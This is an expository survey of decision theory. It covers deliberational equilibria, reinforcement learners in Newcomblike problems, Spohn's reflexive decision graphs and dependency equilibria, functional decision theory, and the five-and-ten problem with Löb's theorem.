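Joyce holds that Johnny may either press or not press. In Joyce's 2009 account, an agent at equilibrium has to "pick" between acts, as someone picks between two identical tins in a shop. Johnny's credence of 0.10 that he will press reflects how strongly he is motivated to press, and an observer might find that he behaves as if he were randomising. But the low credence doesn't mean that pressing is a worse choice.

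This permits Johnny to act only if his choice is final. If he can still change his mind, the other act starts to look better as soon as he picks one, and he is drawn back to equilibrium. Joyce accepts this. The equilibrium explains why an agent may regard the acts as equally good, but the agent then picks one without a reason to prefer it.

### Where deliberation starts

Equilibria exist under fairly mild conditions. Arntzenius assumes that there are finitely many acts and states, and that small changes in the agent's credences never cause a jump in the updating rule's output. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one set of credences that the rule leaves unchanged. The second assumption can fail if, for example, a predictor rewards people for having a credence in an act strictly between 0 and 1.

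There can also be more than one equilibrium. Suppose an agent and its copy, in separate rooms, each press a left or a right button. Each gets 2 if both press left, 1 if both press right, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the agent's credence that it will press left, and also its credence that its copy will. Pressing left is then worth 2p and pressing right is worth 1 − p. They tie at p = 1/3, but here each act looks better as the agent becomes surer of it. If p starts above 1/3, deliberation ends with both pressing left, and if p starts below 1/3, it ends with both pressing right and getting half as much.

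It is hard to see why an initial hunch should make this difference to what is rational. Arntzenius responds by requiring an ideally rational agent to be in the equilibrium with the highest utility. But an agent that is sure it will press right values pressing right at 1 and pressing left at 0, so under CDT it has no reason to move to the better equilibrium. Finding that equilibrium requires comparing whole states of mind by their results, much as an observer compares agents. Arntzenius can reply that an ideally rational agent would never have been in the worse equilibrium, but ordinary people deliberate step by step from an initial hunch, which can lead them there.

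The updating rule can matter too. The rule Joyce gives as an example never raises an act's probability from zero, so a traveller who starts out certain that she will go to Aleppo would stay certain, even though going is worth 0 to her and staying is worth 90. Under the Nash map with k = 100, her credence in going would drop to about 0.53 in one step.

Agents can also differ in which credences they hold fixed. Joyce distinguishes "free" from "constrained" updating. Free updating keeps the probability of the lesion given each act fixed, so the statistics don't limit what you can learn about yourself from a stronger inclination to shoot. Constrained updating keeps the probability of each act fixed given the presence or absence of the lesion, so you still assume a 10% chance of shooting if you lack the lesion.

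With the 2011 numbers for Murder Lesion, free and constrained updating both lead to a credence of 0.25 in the lesion, but the credence in shooting is about 0.32 with free updating and 0.275 with constrained updating. Joyce leans towards constrained updating but has no decisive argument for it. The difference doesn't affect which acts Joyce permits. It matters more to Arntzenius, whose theory is about which credences to have. He considers free updating the natural method but doesn't make it part of the theory.

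### Programs that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out acts, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour acts that have brought high rewards. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each act brings. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners in settings where rewards depend on the policy as well as the act. For instance, other drivers might cut in front of a self-driving car more often because they know that cars of its type are cautious.

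In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability that the learner's policy gives it. One-boxing pays 10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing pays 15 or 5 in the same two cases. A learner that takes one box with probability p earns 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to take one box. But under any fixed policy, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. If the learner settles on a policy, it will therefore take both boxes every time and earn 5 instead of 10.

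Bell and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. They assume that the learner eventually chooses only the acts with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If it settled on a policy that included an act worse than some alternative under that policy, its estimates would be higher for the alternative, and it would drop the act. The learner can therefore settle only on a policy whose acts are all optimal given that policy. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and call such a policy ratifiable. The learner satisfies Jeffrey's test without having any beliefs about predictors.

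The result depends on the predictor responding to the policy. If the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy of 90%, one-boxing yields 9 on average and two-boxing yields 6, so an ordinary learner can learn that one-boxing is better. This may be why Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility. In discussions of Newcomb's problem, that usually means one-boxing.

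Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' basic version of Death in Damascus, the reward is 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, whichever city the agent chooses, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An "ε-greedy" learner chooses the act with the highest estimated reward except on rare occasions when it explores. It cannot settle on the ratifiable policy because it never gives both cities equal probability. A "softmax" learner can, because it makes acts with higher estimated rewards more probable without always choosing the best one. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes it favour the better acts more strongly.

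Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The researchers ran 20,000 trials at each of a range of cooling speeds, except in one narrow part of the range, where they ran 510,000 per speed. They counted a learner as settled if it valued going to Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. Learners settled reliably when the temperature fell slowly enough.

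Slow cooling isn't always enough to make a learner settle. In one game, the learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. Playing rock every time would guarantee a draw, worth 0, but isn't ratifiable because paper would beat the opponent's rock. Mixing the three moves equally is ratifiable but averages −3. Bell and colleagues showed five runs each of softmax and ε-greedy learners and conjectured that neither kind can settle in this game. They proved that softmax learners almost surely never settle in another three-act problem, where the learning process pushes them away from a ratifiable policy.

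An agent can avoid these results by evaluating whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for cases where an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to some possibilities. Their agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across a set of hypotheses is highest.

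They tested it on a Newcomb's problem in which one-boxing pays 10 or 0 and two-boxing pays 11 or 1, with the higher amount paid if the predictor forecast one-boxing. If the predictor has accuracy α and the agent takes one box with probability p, the probability of a one-box forecast is p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward is 10 times this probability plus 1 − p, so it increases with p when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, always taking one box earns an average of 9 and always taking both earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, with accuracies from 0.5 to 1, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

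Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had to plan but had nothing to learn. Since it already had a complete description of the problem, looking for the worst hypothesis should also have made no difference. They report that the same approach is optimal in Death in Damascus but give no figures. Bell and colleagues' learners have to estimate rewards from experience, and they do this for each act, not for the policy they are following at the time. Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead learn to predict rewards from its whole policy, but they don't know how practical this would be.

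## Putting the decision itself into the causal model

The learners that settle on taking both boxes compare the outcomes of each act while holding the policy behind it fixed. Similarly, an ordinary causal graph can't show what the state of mind behind an act might cause besides the act itself. Spohn's reflexive models can represent these other effects, and Spohn bases the causal case for one-boxing on this difference.

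### Acts, occurrences and decisions

Spohn's graphs contain three kinds of variable. Action nodes are variables the agent can set directly, such as whether it takes one box or two. Occurrence nodes represent anything else that happens, such as the forecast or the payout. Decision nodes represent the agent's state of deciding, and each of their values is a combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. Most decision theorists use "decision node" for the act itself, which makes it easy to forget that people can decide at one time and act at another. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory has a similar node that represents a computation instead.

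Spohn motivates decision nodes by asking which plans a person can carry out. The fastest way to find lost glasses is to look in the office if the glasses are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge, but nobody can follow this plan without already knowing where the glasses are. People can make an act depend only on what they will know when they act, and Spohn thinks they will at least know their own decision situation. He had already argued in *Strategic Rationality* that a plan should specify an act for each state of mind the agent might later be in. Ulysses made such a plan when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted.

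A reflexive decision graph is a causal graph in which causes come before their effects and two further conditions hold:

- Each action node has exactly one parent, which is a decision node.
- Each decision node has at least one action node among its direct effects.

The first condition is compatible with people sometimes deciding twice about the same thing, because the graph represents the agent's own view at the time. In Spohn's example, a woman sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later firmly decides not to. An observer can say that she made two decisions, but if she had already expected to decide again when she promised, she would not yet have decided.

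Spohn rejects some stricter conditions. A single decision can cover a whole course of action. It can come long before the act, as when people choose a holiday destination months ahead. It can also have effects besides the act, since people often reveal their intentions through expressions and gestures. Spohn says his entire argument "stands and falls" with the possibility of such side effects.

### The toxin puzzle

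Spohn finds the effect of an early decision easiest to see in a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and the payment depends only on its result. By noon you will have nothing to gain from drinking. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

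Suppose you would give up $500 to avoid feeling ill. If you decide at noon, your decision comes too late to influence the scan, and not drinking is $500 better whatever the scanner found. If you decide before midnight, your decision influences both the scan and what you do at noon. With a perfect scanner, deciding to drink is then worth $9,500, and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. If the scanner is right with probability r in either case, deciding to drink is better when

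10,000r − 500 > 10,000(1 − r)

which means that r only has to be above 0.525.

Every arrow in the model of the early decision runs forward in time, so CDT can recommend deciding to drink. At noon you carry out the decision. Spohn counts people as decided only if they intend to stick to their decision and refuse to reconsider it. Someone who plans to hold the intention until midnight and then drop it has therefore not decided to drink.

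Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, treats the time of the decision as something the agent can choose. The agent can decide this evening or wait until noon, and deciding this evening has the higher expected utility.

### Removing the decision node

The larger model and the ordinary one are supposed to represent the same decision. To connect them, Spohn uses a rule for removing a variable from a causal graph. If the variable transmitted one variable's influence to another, a direct arrow replaces the chain. If it caused two other variables, an arrow runs from the earlier one to the later one. For example, falling air pressure moves a barometer and then brings a storm. Removing air pressure from the graph leaves an arrow from the barometer to the storm, although barometers don't affect the weather. An arrow in a smaller graph can therefore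 reflect an omitted common cause.

In the toxin puzzle, the early decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. The scan comes first, so the usual rule would leave an arrow from the scan to the act. But acts have no parents in the agent's own model, so Spohn next deletes every arrow into the act, as in the truncated factorization. This would delete the arrow from the scan too, and not drinking would again look best.

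Spohn therefore changes the rule for decision nodes so that the new arrows always run from the act to the decision's other effects, even when those effects come earlier. He calls the resulting arrow from drinking at noon to the scan the midnight before a "shadow arrow". It represents only that the decision caused both, not backward causation. His term for removing the decision node and then deleting the arrows into the act is "truncated reduction".

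This change determines what the agent should do, so it needs a good justification. Spohn argues that the timing of the decision's other effects should make no difference. Suppose another scanner detects traces of the same decision an hour after you drink. Under the usual rule, the model would keep the arrow from the act to the later scan but lose the act's connection with the midnight scan, even though the decision causes both results in the same way. This is a reason to treat the two scans alike, but a causal decision theorist could do that by ignoring both correlations. Spohn keeps them because without them the smaller model would lose the information that the decision has these effects. Whether the agent should use that information depends on whether, in choosing the act, it is still making the decision that affects the scan.

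Like Eells, Spohn assumes that agents know their own decision situation when they decide. This also risks circularity, because if that situation were the whole reflexive model, the model would have to be a value of one of its own variables. Spohn avoids this by identifying the situation with the smaller model, the truncated reduction, which contains all the beliefs and desires that bear on the choice. The reflexive model adds only the agent's belief that it is in that situation and whatever follows from this belief, such as how likely it is to perform each act. Agents can therefore assign probabilities to their acts in the reflexive model without using those probabilities to choose.

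Leaving this self-knowledge out of the smaller model also affects the recommendation. An early decision screens off the act from the scan, so an agent who already knew its decision would learn nothing more about the scan from drinking. Eells used this kind of reasoning to defend two-boxing. Spohn's smaller model does not yet treat the decision as known, so the act still carries information about the decision's other effects.

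### Two models of Newcomb's problem

Eells assumed that some earlier factor influences the forecast and, through the decision, the act. Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself is the common cause of both. The table gives the expected values for a predictor with 90% accuracy, where q is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full.

| | Earlier factor as common cause (Eells) | Decision as common cause (Spohn) |
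|---|---|---|
| Arrows to forecast and act | factor → forecast; factor → decision → act | decision → forecast; decision → act |
| After removing the decision | no arrow between act and forecast | act → forecast |
| Take one box | q × $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $101,000 |

In Eells's model, removing the decision leaves an arrow from the earlier factor to the act, and the next step deletes that arrow. The act is then independent of the forecast, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. In Spohn's model, the shadow arrow makes the forecast depend on the act.

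EDT gives the same values as Spohn's model, but Spohn uses a correlation between an act and something the act doesn't cause only when the decision causes both. In the Smoking Lesion, Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person who wants to smoke should do so. He then imagines that the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case, he thinks a rational person would neither smoke nor want to. This is plausible if the desire would go away once the person understood its effects. But if it is a craving that persists whatever the person decides, abstaining would give up the pleasure without preventing any harm.

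Spohn argues from the predictor's success that the decision is the common cause. A predictor who went by the shape of people's noses could succeed only by luck. He thinks it more likely that the predictor has noticed something about how people decide. An agent that considers itself rational should hope that the predictor has the same theory of it as it has of itself. But Spohn doesn't claim that the agent must accept this model, because the story leaves open how the predictor works. Neal's predictors, which sort people by age or education, fit Eells's model better.

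An agent that gave Spohn's model any serious chance of being right would have reason to take one box. Doing so gains $799,000 if Spohn's model is right and loses $1,000 if Eells's is, so it is better on average if the agent's credence in Spohn's model is above 1,000/800,000, or 0.00125. A two-boxer can reply that anyone still deciding in front of the boxes should have zero credence in Spohn's model, because a decision made then comes too late to influence the forecast.

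Spohn also considers a version with one round a day for a hundred days. If taking both boxes is the only rational choice in the last round, a predictor who understands the agent will foresee it. The agent then has no reputation to protect in the round before, so it should take both boxes there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first day. The agent ends up with $100,000 instead of $100 million. Spohn finds this absurd and takes it as a reason to doubt two-boxing even in a single round. If one-boxing is rational in the last round, the same backward reasoning supports it in every round.

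### When the agent has decided

People usually start thinking about Newcomb's problem when they first hear of it, so it seems that they can't have decided earlier. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this only by deliberating. You have probably believed for years that no polar bears live wild in Africa, without ever having considered the question. Similarly, he says, people often find on reflection that they had already made up their minds. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but not of his account of the toxin puzzle, where the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

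Neal objects that this contradicts the ordinary idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. In Neal's version of the problem, participants have ample time, and paper and pencil, after the predictor has filled the boxes. They may have thought about the choice before, but they are free to change their minds. They are free in the sense that their later reasoning can affect what they do, which is compatible with an unbroken chain of causes. Spohn himself defended two-boxing for more than twenty years before changing his mind, which supports Neal's objection.

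The polar bear example doesn't fully answer this objection. Almost anyone who thinks about polar bears in Africa reaches the same answer immediately, whereas careful people go back and forth about Newcomb's problem. Someone's earlier state may still determine what they decide, but perhaps only by influencing the deliberation that follows. The earlier state would then be the factor in Eells's model, and the decision would come after the forecast. Spohn accepts that an agent can reopen the question in front of the boxes and end up taking both. He regards this as a departure from the agent's rational intention, not as evidence that the intention was wrong.

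Another objection is that a past decision can't bind the person who has to act on it. At noon, you remember deciding to drink the toxin, but you also know that drinking it will gain you nothing. You can treat the earlier decision as advice from your past self and ignore it. If you couldn't ignore it, you would have made the real choice the evening before, not at noon.

People carry out unpleasant plans without reconsidering them, and it is easy to write a program that stores a decision and later acts on it without recalculating. So early decisions are possible. But a causal decision theorist can accept this and still recommend two-boxing, as Joyce does, to anyone who is undecided in front of the boxes. Spohn's model supports one-boxing most clearly when the agent decided before the forecast and doesn't want to reconsider.

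### Decisions as extended processes

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to make Spohn's early decision less strange by treating a decision as a process rather than a momentary event. They compare it to a golf swing. The ball has already left the club when the golfer follows through, but golfers who don't follow through tend to hit bad shots, because the parts of a swing are not independent. In their view, the interview with the predictor and the final choice are likewise parts of one process, which the player's rationality holds together. They therefore amend Spohn's model so that the common cause is the first stage of this process. A player may change her mind several times after the interview and still be in the same process.

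Viger and colleagues imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons like a two-boxer. Once she has hit the ball, following through can't improve the shot and might hurt her, so she plans to stop as soon as she hits it. She then hits one bad shot after another. In Newcomb's problem, a player might likewise convince herself that she will take one box, then take both at the last moment. They expect the predictor to have noticed signs of this too.

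The example shows why a golfer shouldn't plan to stop her swing early, but not that stopping would affect a ball already in the air. If a noise startles her just after she hits the ball, she can stop her swing and the shot will be just as good. A two-boxer can say the same about someone who thinks of a new argument after the predictor has filled the boxes. Viger and colleagues would answer that the new thought also comes from the player's earlier psychology, and that the predictor is sensitive to where it leads. But if the player has not yet had the thought, her earlier psychology again looks like a factor that comes before the decision.

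The proposal does distinguish the player from someone who replaces her. If she falls ill after the interview and a friend plays instead, nothing connects the friend's choice with the contents of the box, and Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both. They also hold that a rational choice must cohere with the rest of a person's beliefs and desires. But coherence alone doesn't favour one-boxing, since someone who has always accepted the causal argument would be acting in character by taking both boxes. To reach one-boxing, Viger and colleagues add that a rational player should do whatever reliably brings the most money. Two-boxers dispute this when the money is already in place.

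### Problems with several decisions

Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle each need only one action node and one decision node. Once Spohn removes the decision node, the agent can choose the act with the highest expected utility given the remaining probabilities. With several decision nodes, the agent must also account for how its beliefs and desires might change between decisions. Spohn says he doesn't know the rule for such cases and thinks nobody does.

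Spohn would start with the last decision. No others follow it, so the ordinary rule applies, and the agent can then work backwards to the present. Under sophisticated choice, agents predict what they will do later and make the best present choice given that prediction. In the toxin puzzle, they foresee that they won't drink the toxin, so they fail to form the intention to drink it. Under resolute choice, agents settle present and future acts together and can collect the $10,000. Spohn's graphs can represent both methods by placing decision nodes at different times.

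Working backwards is harder when an agent expects its desires to change. Spohn proposes that agents rank their possible future states of mind as superior, inferior or incomparable. For example, being better informed is superior, and having forgotten something is inferior. Agents should seek superior states and guard against inferior ones. The proposal makes sense of Ulysses's order to his crew, but it relies on a ranking that expected utility doesn't supply.

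Spohn argues that the lack of a general rule doesn't affect his treatment of the two puzzles, which is true once the time of the decision is given. But he also says that the agent chooses when to decide, and this choice seems to need its own decision, made before the one in the graph. A model with a single decision node can show that deciding early is better, but it can't represent the agent choosing to decide early. According to the University of Konstanz, a later project led by Spohn includes the question of whether to commit early or decide as late as possible.

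### Dependency equilibria

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's act. In Spohn's version, the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for Bob. Joint defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Spohn regards a theory that rules out rational cooperation as refuted, and introduces dependency equilibria to allow it.

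A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution p over pairs of acts. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, Ann's act may be correlated with Bob's. Where u is Ann's utility, the condition for Ann is that, for every act a that has positive probability and every alternative a′,

sum over b of p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ sum over b of p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

Here b ranges over Bob's acts. A matching condition holds for Bob. Each player therefore maximises expected utility conditional on their own act, as a follower of EDT would.

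For instance, suppose the probability is 0.375 that both cooperate, 0.375 that both defect, and 0.125 for each mixed outcome. If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.75, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to her. If she defects, Bob cooperates with probability 0.25, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Neither act is better for her, and the same is true for Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

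The definition can't be applied when both players are certain to cooperate. Defecting then has probability zero, so the probability that Bob defects given that Ann does is undefined. Spohn solves this with a sequence of distributions that converge to p and give every pair of acts a positive probability. The distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if, for at least one such sequence, Ann's inequality and Bob's both hold when each side is replaced by its limit.

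To apply this to joint cooperation, let ε be a small positive number. Both cooperate with probability 1 − ε, each mixed outcome has probability ε², and both defect with the remaining probability, ε − 2ε². As ε shrinks, Ann's conditional expected utilities change as follows:

| ε | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.978 | 1.222 |
| 0.01 | 1.9998 | 1.020 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 |

Joint cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium. In this sequence, Ann rarely defects, and when she does, Bob nearly always defects too. If each instead defected independently with probability ε, Bob would still almost certainly cooperate when Ann defected, so defecting would be worth nearly 3 to her. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so this result shows that certain beliefs would support cooperation, not that the players ought to hold them.

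The definition is permissive in other games as well. Spohn proves that any pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so joint defection still qualifies. Spohn prefers joint cooperation because no dependency equilibrium in this game gives either player more than 2.

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibria (1974) also allow the players' acts to be correlated, but they don't support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In one interpretation, a mediator picks a pair of acts at random and privately tells each player which act to perform. Ann then considers whether she would do better by disobeying, holding Bob's probabilities fixed. She would whenever the mediator tells her to cooperate. In a dependency equilibrium, by contrast, Bob's probabilities change when Ann considers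 a different act.

Spohn, writing with Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus, argues that neither Ann nor Bob has to believe that their own act influences the other's, because acts with a common cause can be correlated without influencing each other. Two criminals with a long career together may have come to think alike, and they can still believe this after the police separate them. In the causal graph, their decision nodes influence each other over a period of time, and each decision then causes its own act, with no arrow between the acts.

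Spohn also discusses a shorter argument for cooperating, which he calls the mirror principle. Ann and Bob are in the same situation, so they will act alike, and joint cooperation is better for both than joint defection. Spohn accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument is incomplete, since two players who both defect also act alike. The argument also doesn't apply when the players' situations differ, whereas dependency equilibria don't require symmetry.

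Neal holds that CDT recommends defecting, and compares the game to the impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which everyone's box has the same contents. On this view, similar backgrounds may make Ann's choice evidence about Bob's, but she can't change those backgrounds by cooperating. Spohn agrees that defection follows if the graph has no link between the two decisions. He still argues that the players should see their decisions as linked, even without communicating, because this gives each of them the highest expected payoff. But the benefit of such a link isn't evidence that it exists. If Ann and Bob influenced each other's decisions before their arrest, each can have had a causal reason to decide then to cooperate. If Ann is still undecided in her cell, her decision can no longer affect Bob's.

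## Choosing when you know your own program

Two people make separate decisions even if they think alike, but it is less clear how many decisions there are when two agents run the same program. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) defect, because defecting gives them a better outcome whatever the twin does.

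A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) cooperates. As in the mirror principle, she expects both players to act alike, but her reason is more specific. Her twin is going through the same reasoning and so will reach the same conclusion. She therefore asks only which shared conclusion would be better for her.

### Intervening on a function

FDT treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function, a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work and one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither influences the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Correlation alone is not enough. Two calculators may both happen to be pink, but if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

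A good predictor has some model of the agent, and the model's output depends on the same function as the agent's choice, so FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It recommends smoking in the Smoking Lesion because the lesion doesn't model the agent. Neither EDT nor CDT, in its standard form, recommends both choices.

The formulas for CDT and FDT differ in what the agent intervenes on. With "do" standing for an intervention, they are:

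CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is an expected value, V is utility, and x is what the agent has observed. P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph showing which variables depend on which. For CDT, the arrows in G are causal. For FDT, G also contains variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, with arrows to whatever depends on them. One of these variables, FDT(P, G, x), is the output of the agent's own decision procedure. Its name refers to the model that contains it. This doesn't lead to a regress, because a program can contain a full description of itself and the agent needs only the output's name, not its value.

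In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the act does not change the forecast, as in the earlier calculations. Intervening on the function's output changes both, because arrows run from the function to both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected value under FDT is therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT. In the Smoking Lesion, no arrow runs from the function to the lesion, so the probability of cancer is the same for both outputs and smoking is better by the value of the pleasure.

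This graph looks like Spohn's, but his decision node represents a state of mind that occurs at a particular time. A function's output doesn't occur at any particular time, so in FDT it doesn't matter whether the agent makes up its mind before or after the predictor fills the boxes.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is a forerunner of FDT, but the two theories use observations differently. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (Jessica Taylor, 2020) describes the timeless agent as first updating its beliefs on what it has learned and then considering what each act would imply. FDT's formula does not condition on "Obs = x", and the observation determines only which output the agent intervenes on. FDT is therefore a theory of updateless choice. An agent that follows it and sees a million dollars in a transparent box will still take only that box.

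### An output the program never gives

To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that its function outputs "two boxes". If the function actually outputs "one box", that supposition is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being 7337. A claim about what would follow from it is a logical counterfactual. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible suppositions counterpossibles and have no agreed theory of them.

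Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that updates the agent's beliefs as if a given mathematical sentence were true, but they did not know how to define one. They therefore assume that the agent already has the graph G, just as CDT assumes a causal graph. Researchers have well-developed methods for finding causal arrows by observation and experiment, but no comparable methods for the non-causal arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that Levinstein and Soares also admit that a full account is missing in their later defence of FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

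Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. But no one has proved or refuted the conjecture, so as far as anyone knows, it could be true or false. Nobody reasons that way about what would follow if 7 were even. The comparison therefore suits an agent that hasn't worked out its own output, but an agent that can read its program may work out its output before choosing.

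They also considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function. This leads to the same impossibility, even though other agents do use other functions, because the predictor has modelled the function this agent actually uses. To imagine the contents of the box changing, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting that function as if it behaved like the other one, which again requires supposing that a fixed function has a different output.

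*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) examines one method that uses graphs and another that uses proof search. In the second, an agent that knows its own program and its environment's program can try to prove what it will get from each act, then choose the best one, without being given a graph. This method runs into trouble even in an extremely easy problem.

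### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write this as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe, U, pays 5 if the agent outputs 5 and 10 if it outputs 10. The agent, A, does the following:

1. Search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5 then U pays x, and if A outputs 10 then U pays y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
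2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the agent searches long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find that x is 5 and y is 10 and take the $10.

The reason lies in how logic treats "if". In the agent's logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A is false, the whole sentence is true whatever B is, and logicians call it vacuously true. Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U pays 5, and if A outputs 10 then U pays 0". The agent can reason about P as follows:

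1. Suppose the search would find a proof of P.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the second line of the program makes the agent output 5.
3. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't output 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P for the agent to find, P is true.

So far, this shows only that a proof of P would make P true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

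### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" seems like something any reasonable system should accept for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this only for sentences it can already prove. If P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, this statement amounts to "no contradiction is provable". As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the theorem then implies that if arithmetic proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

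The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true".

1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", since the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof.
3. Putting these together, if L is provable, then P is provable.
4. The system has already proved "if P is provable, then P is true". So if L is provable, P is true.
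5. That is what L amounts to, so the system has now proved L.
6. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and from this and step 4 it proves P.

The steps need only a few modest assumptions about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the most common logics of knowledge and belief also satisfy these assumptions, and become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences like L about what it knows or believes. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

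In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can carry out the earlier reasoning in its own logic, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes P true for the reason given in step 4. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no false statements, but the agent mistakenly uses "if I take the $10, I get 0" as a guide to what taking the $10 would be worth.

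Since the agent searches for a limited time, the proof also has to be short enough to find. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. This version can also help agents, such as a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by reading its opponent's code and cooperating if it finds a proof, of length k or less, that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program can cooperate even though each first needs a proof about the other. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) concludes from this argument that both copies cooperate for every k above some threshold.

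A simpler program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that the proof-searching program can also cooperate with opponents whose code is different. Self-fulfilling proofs are therefore not always a fault. Here, each program cooperates when its search succeeds, and both benefit, whereas in the five-and-ten problem a successful search leads to the worse act.

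### Attempts to avoid spurious proofs

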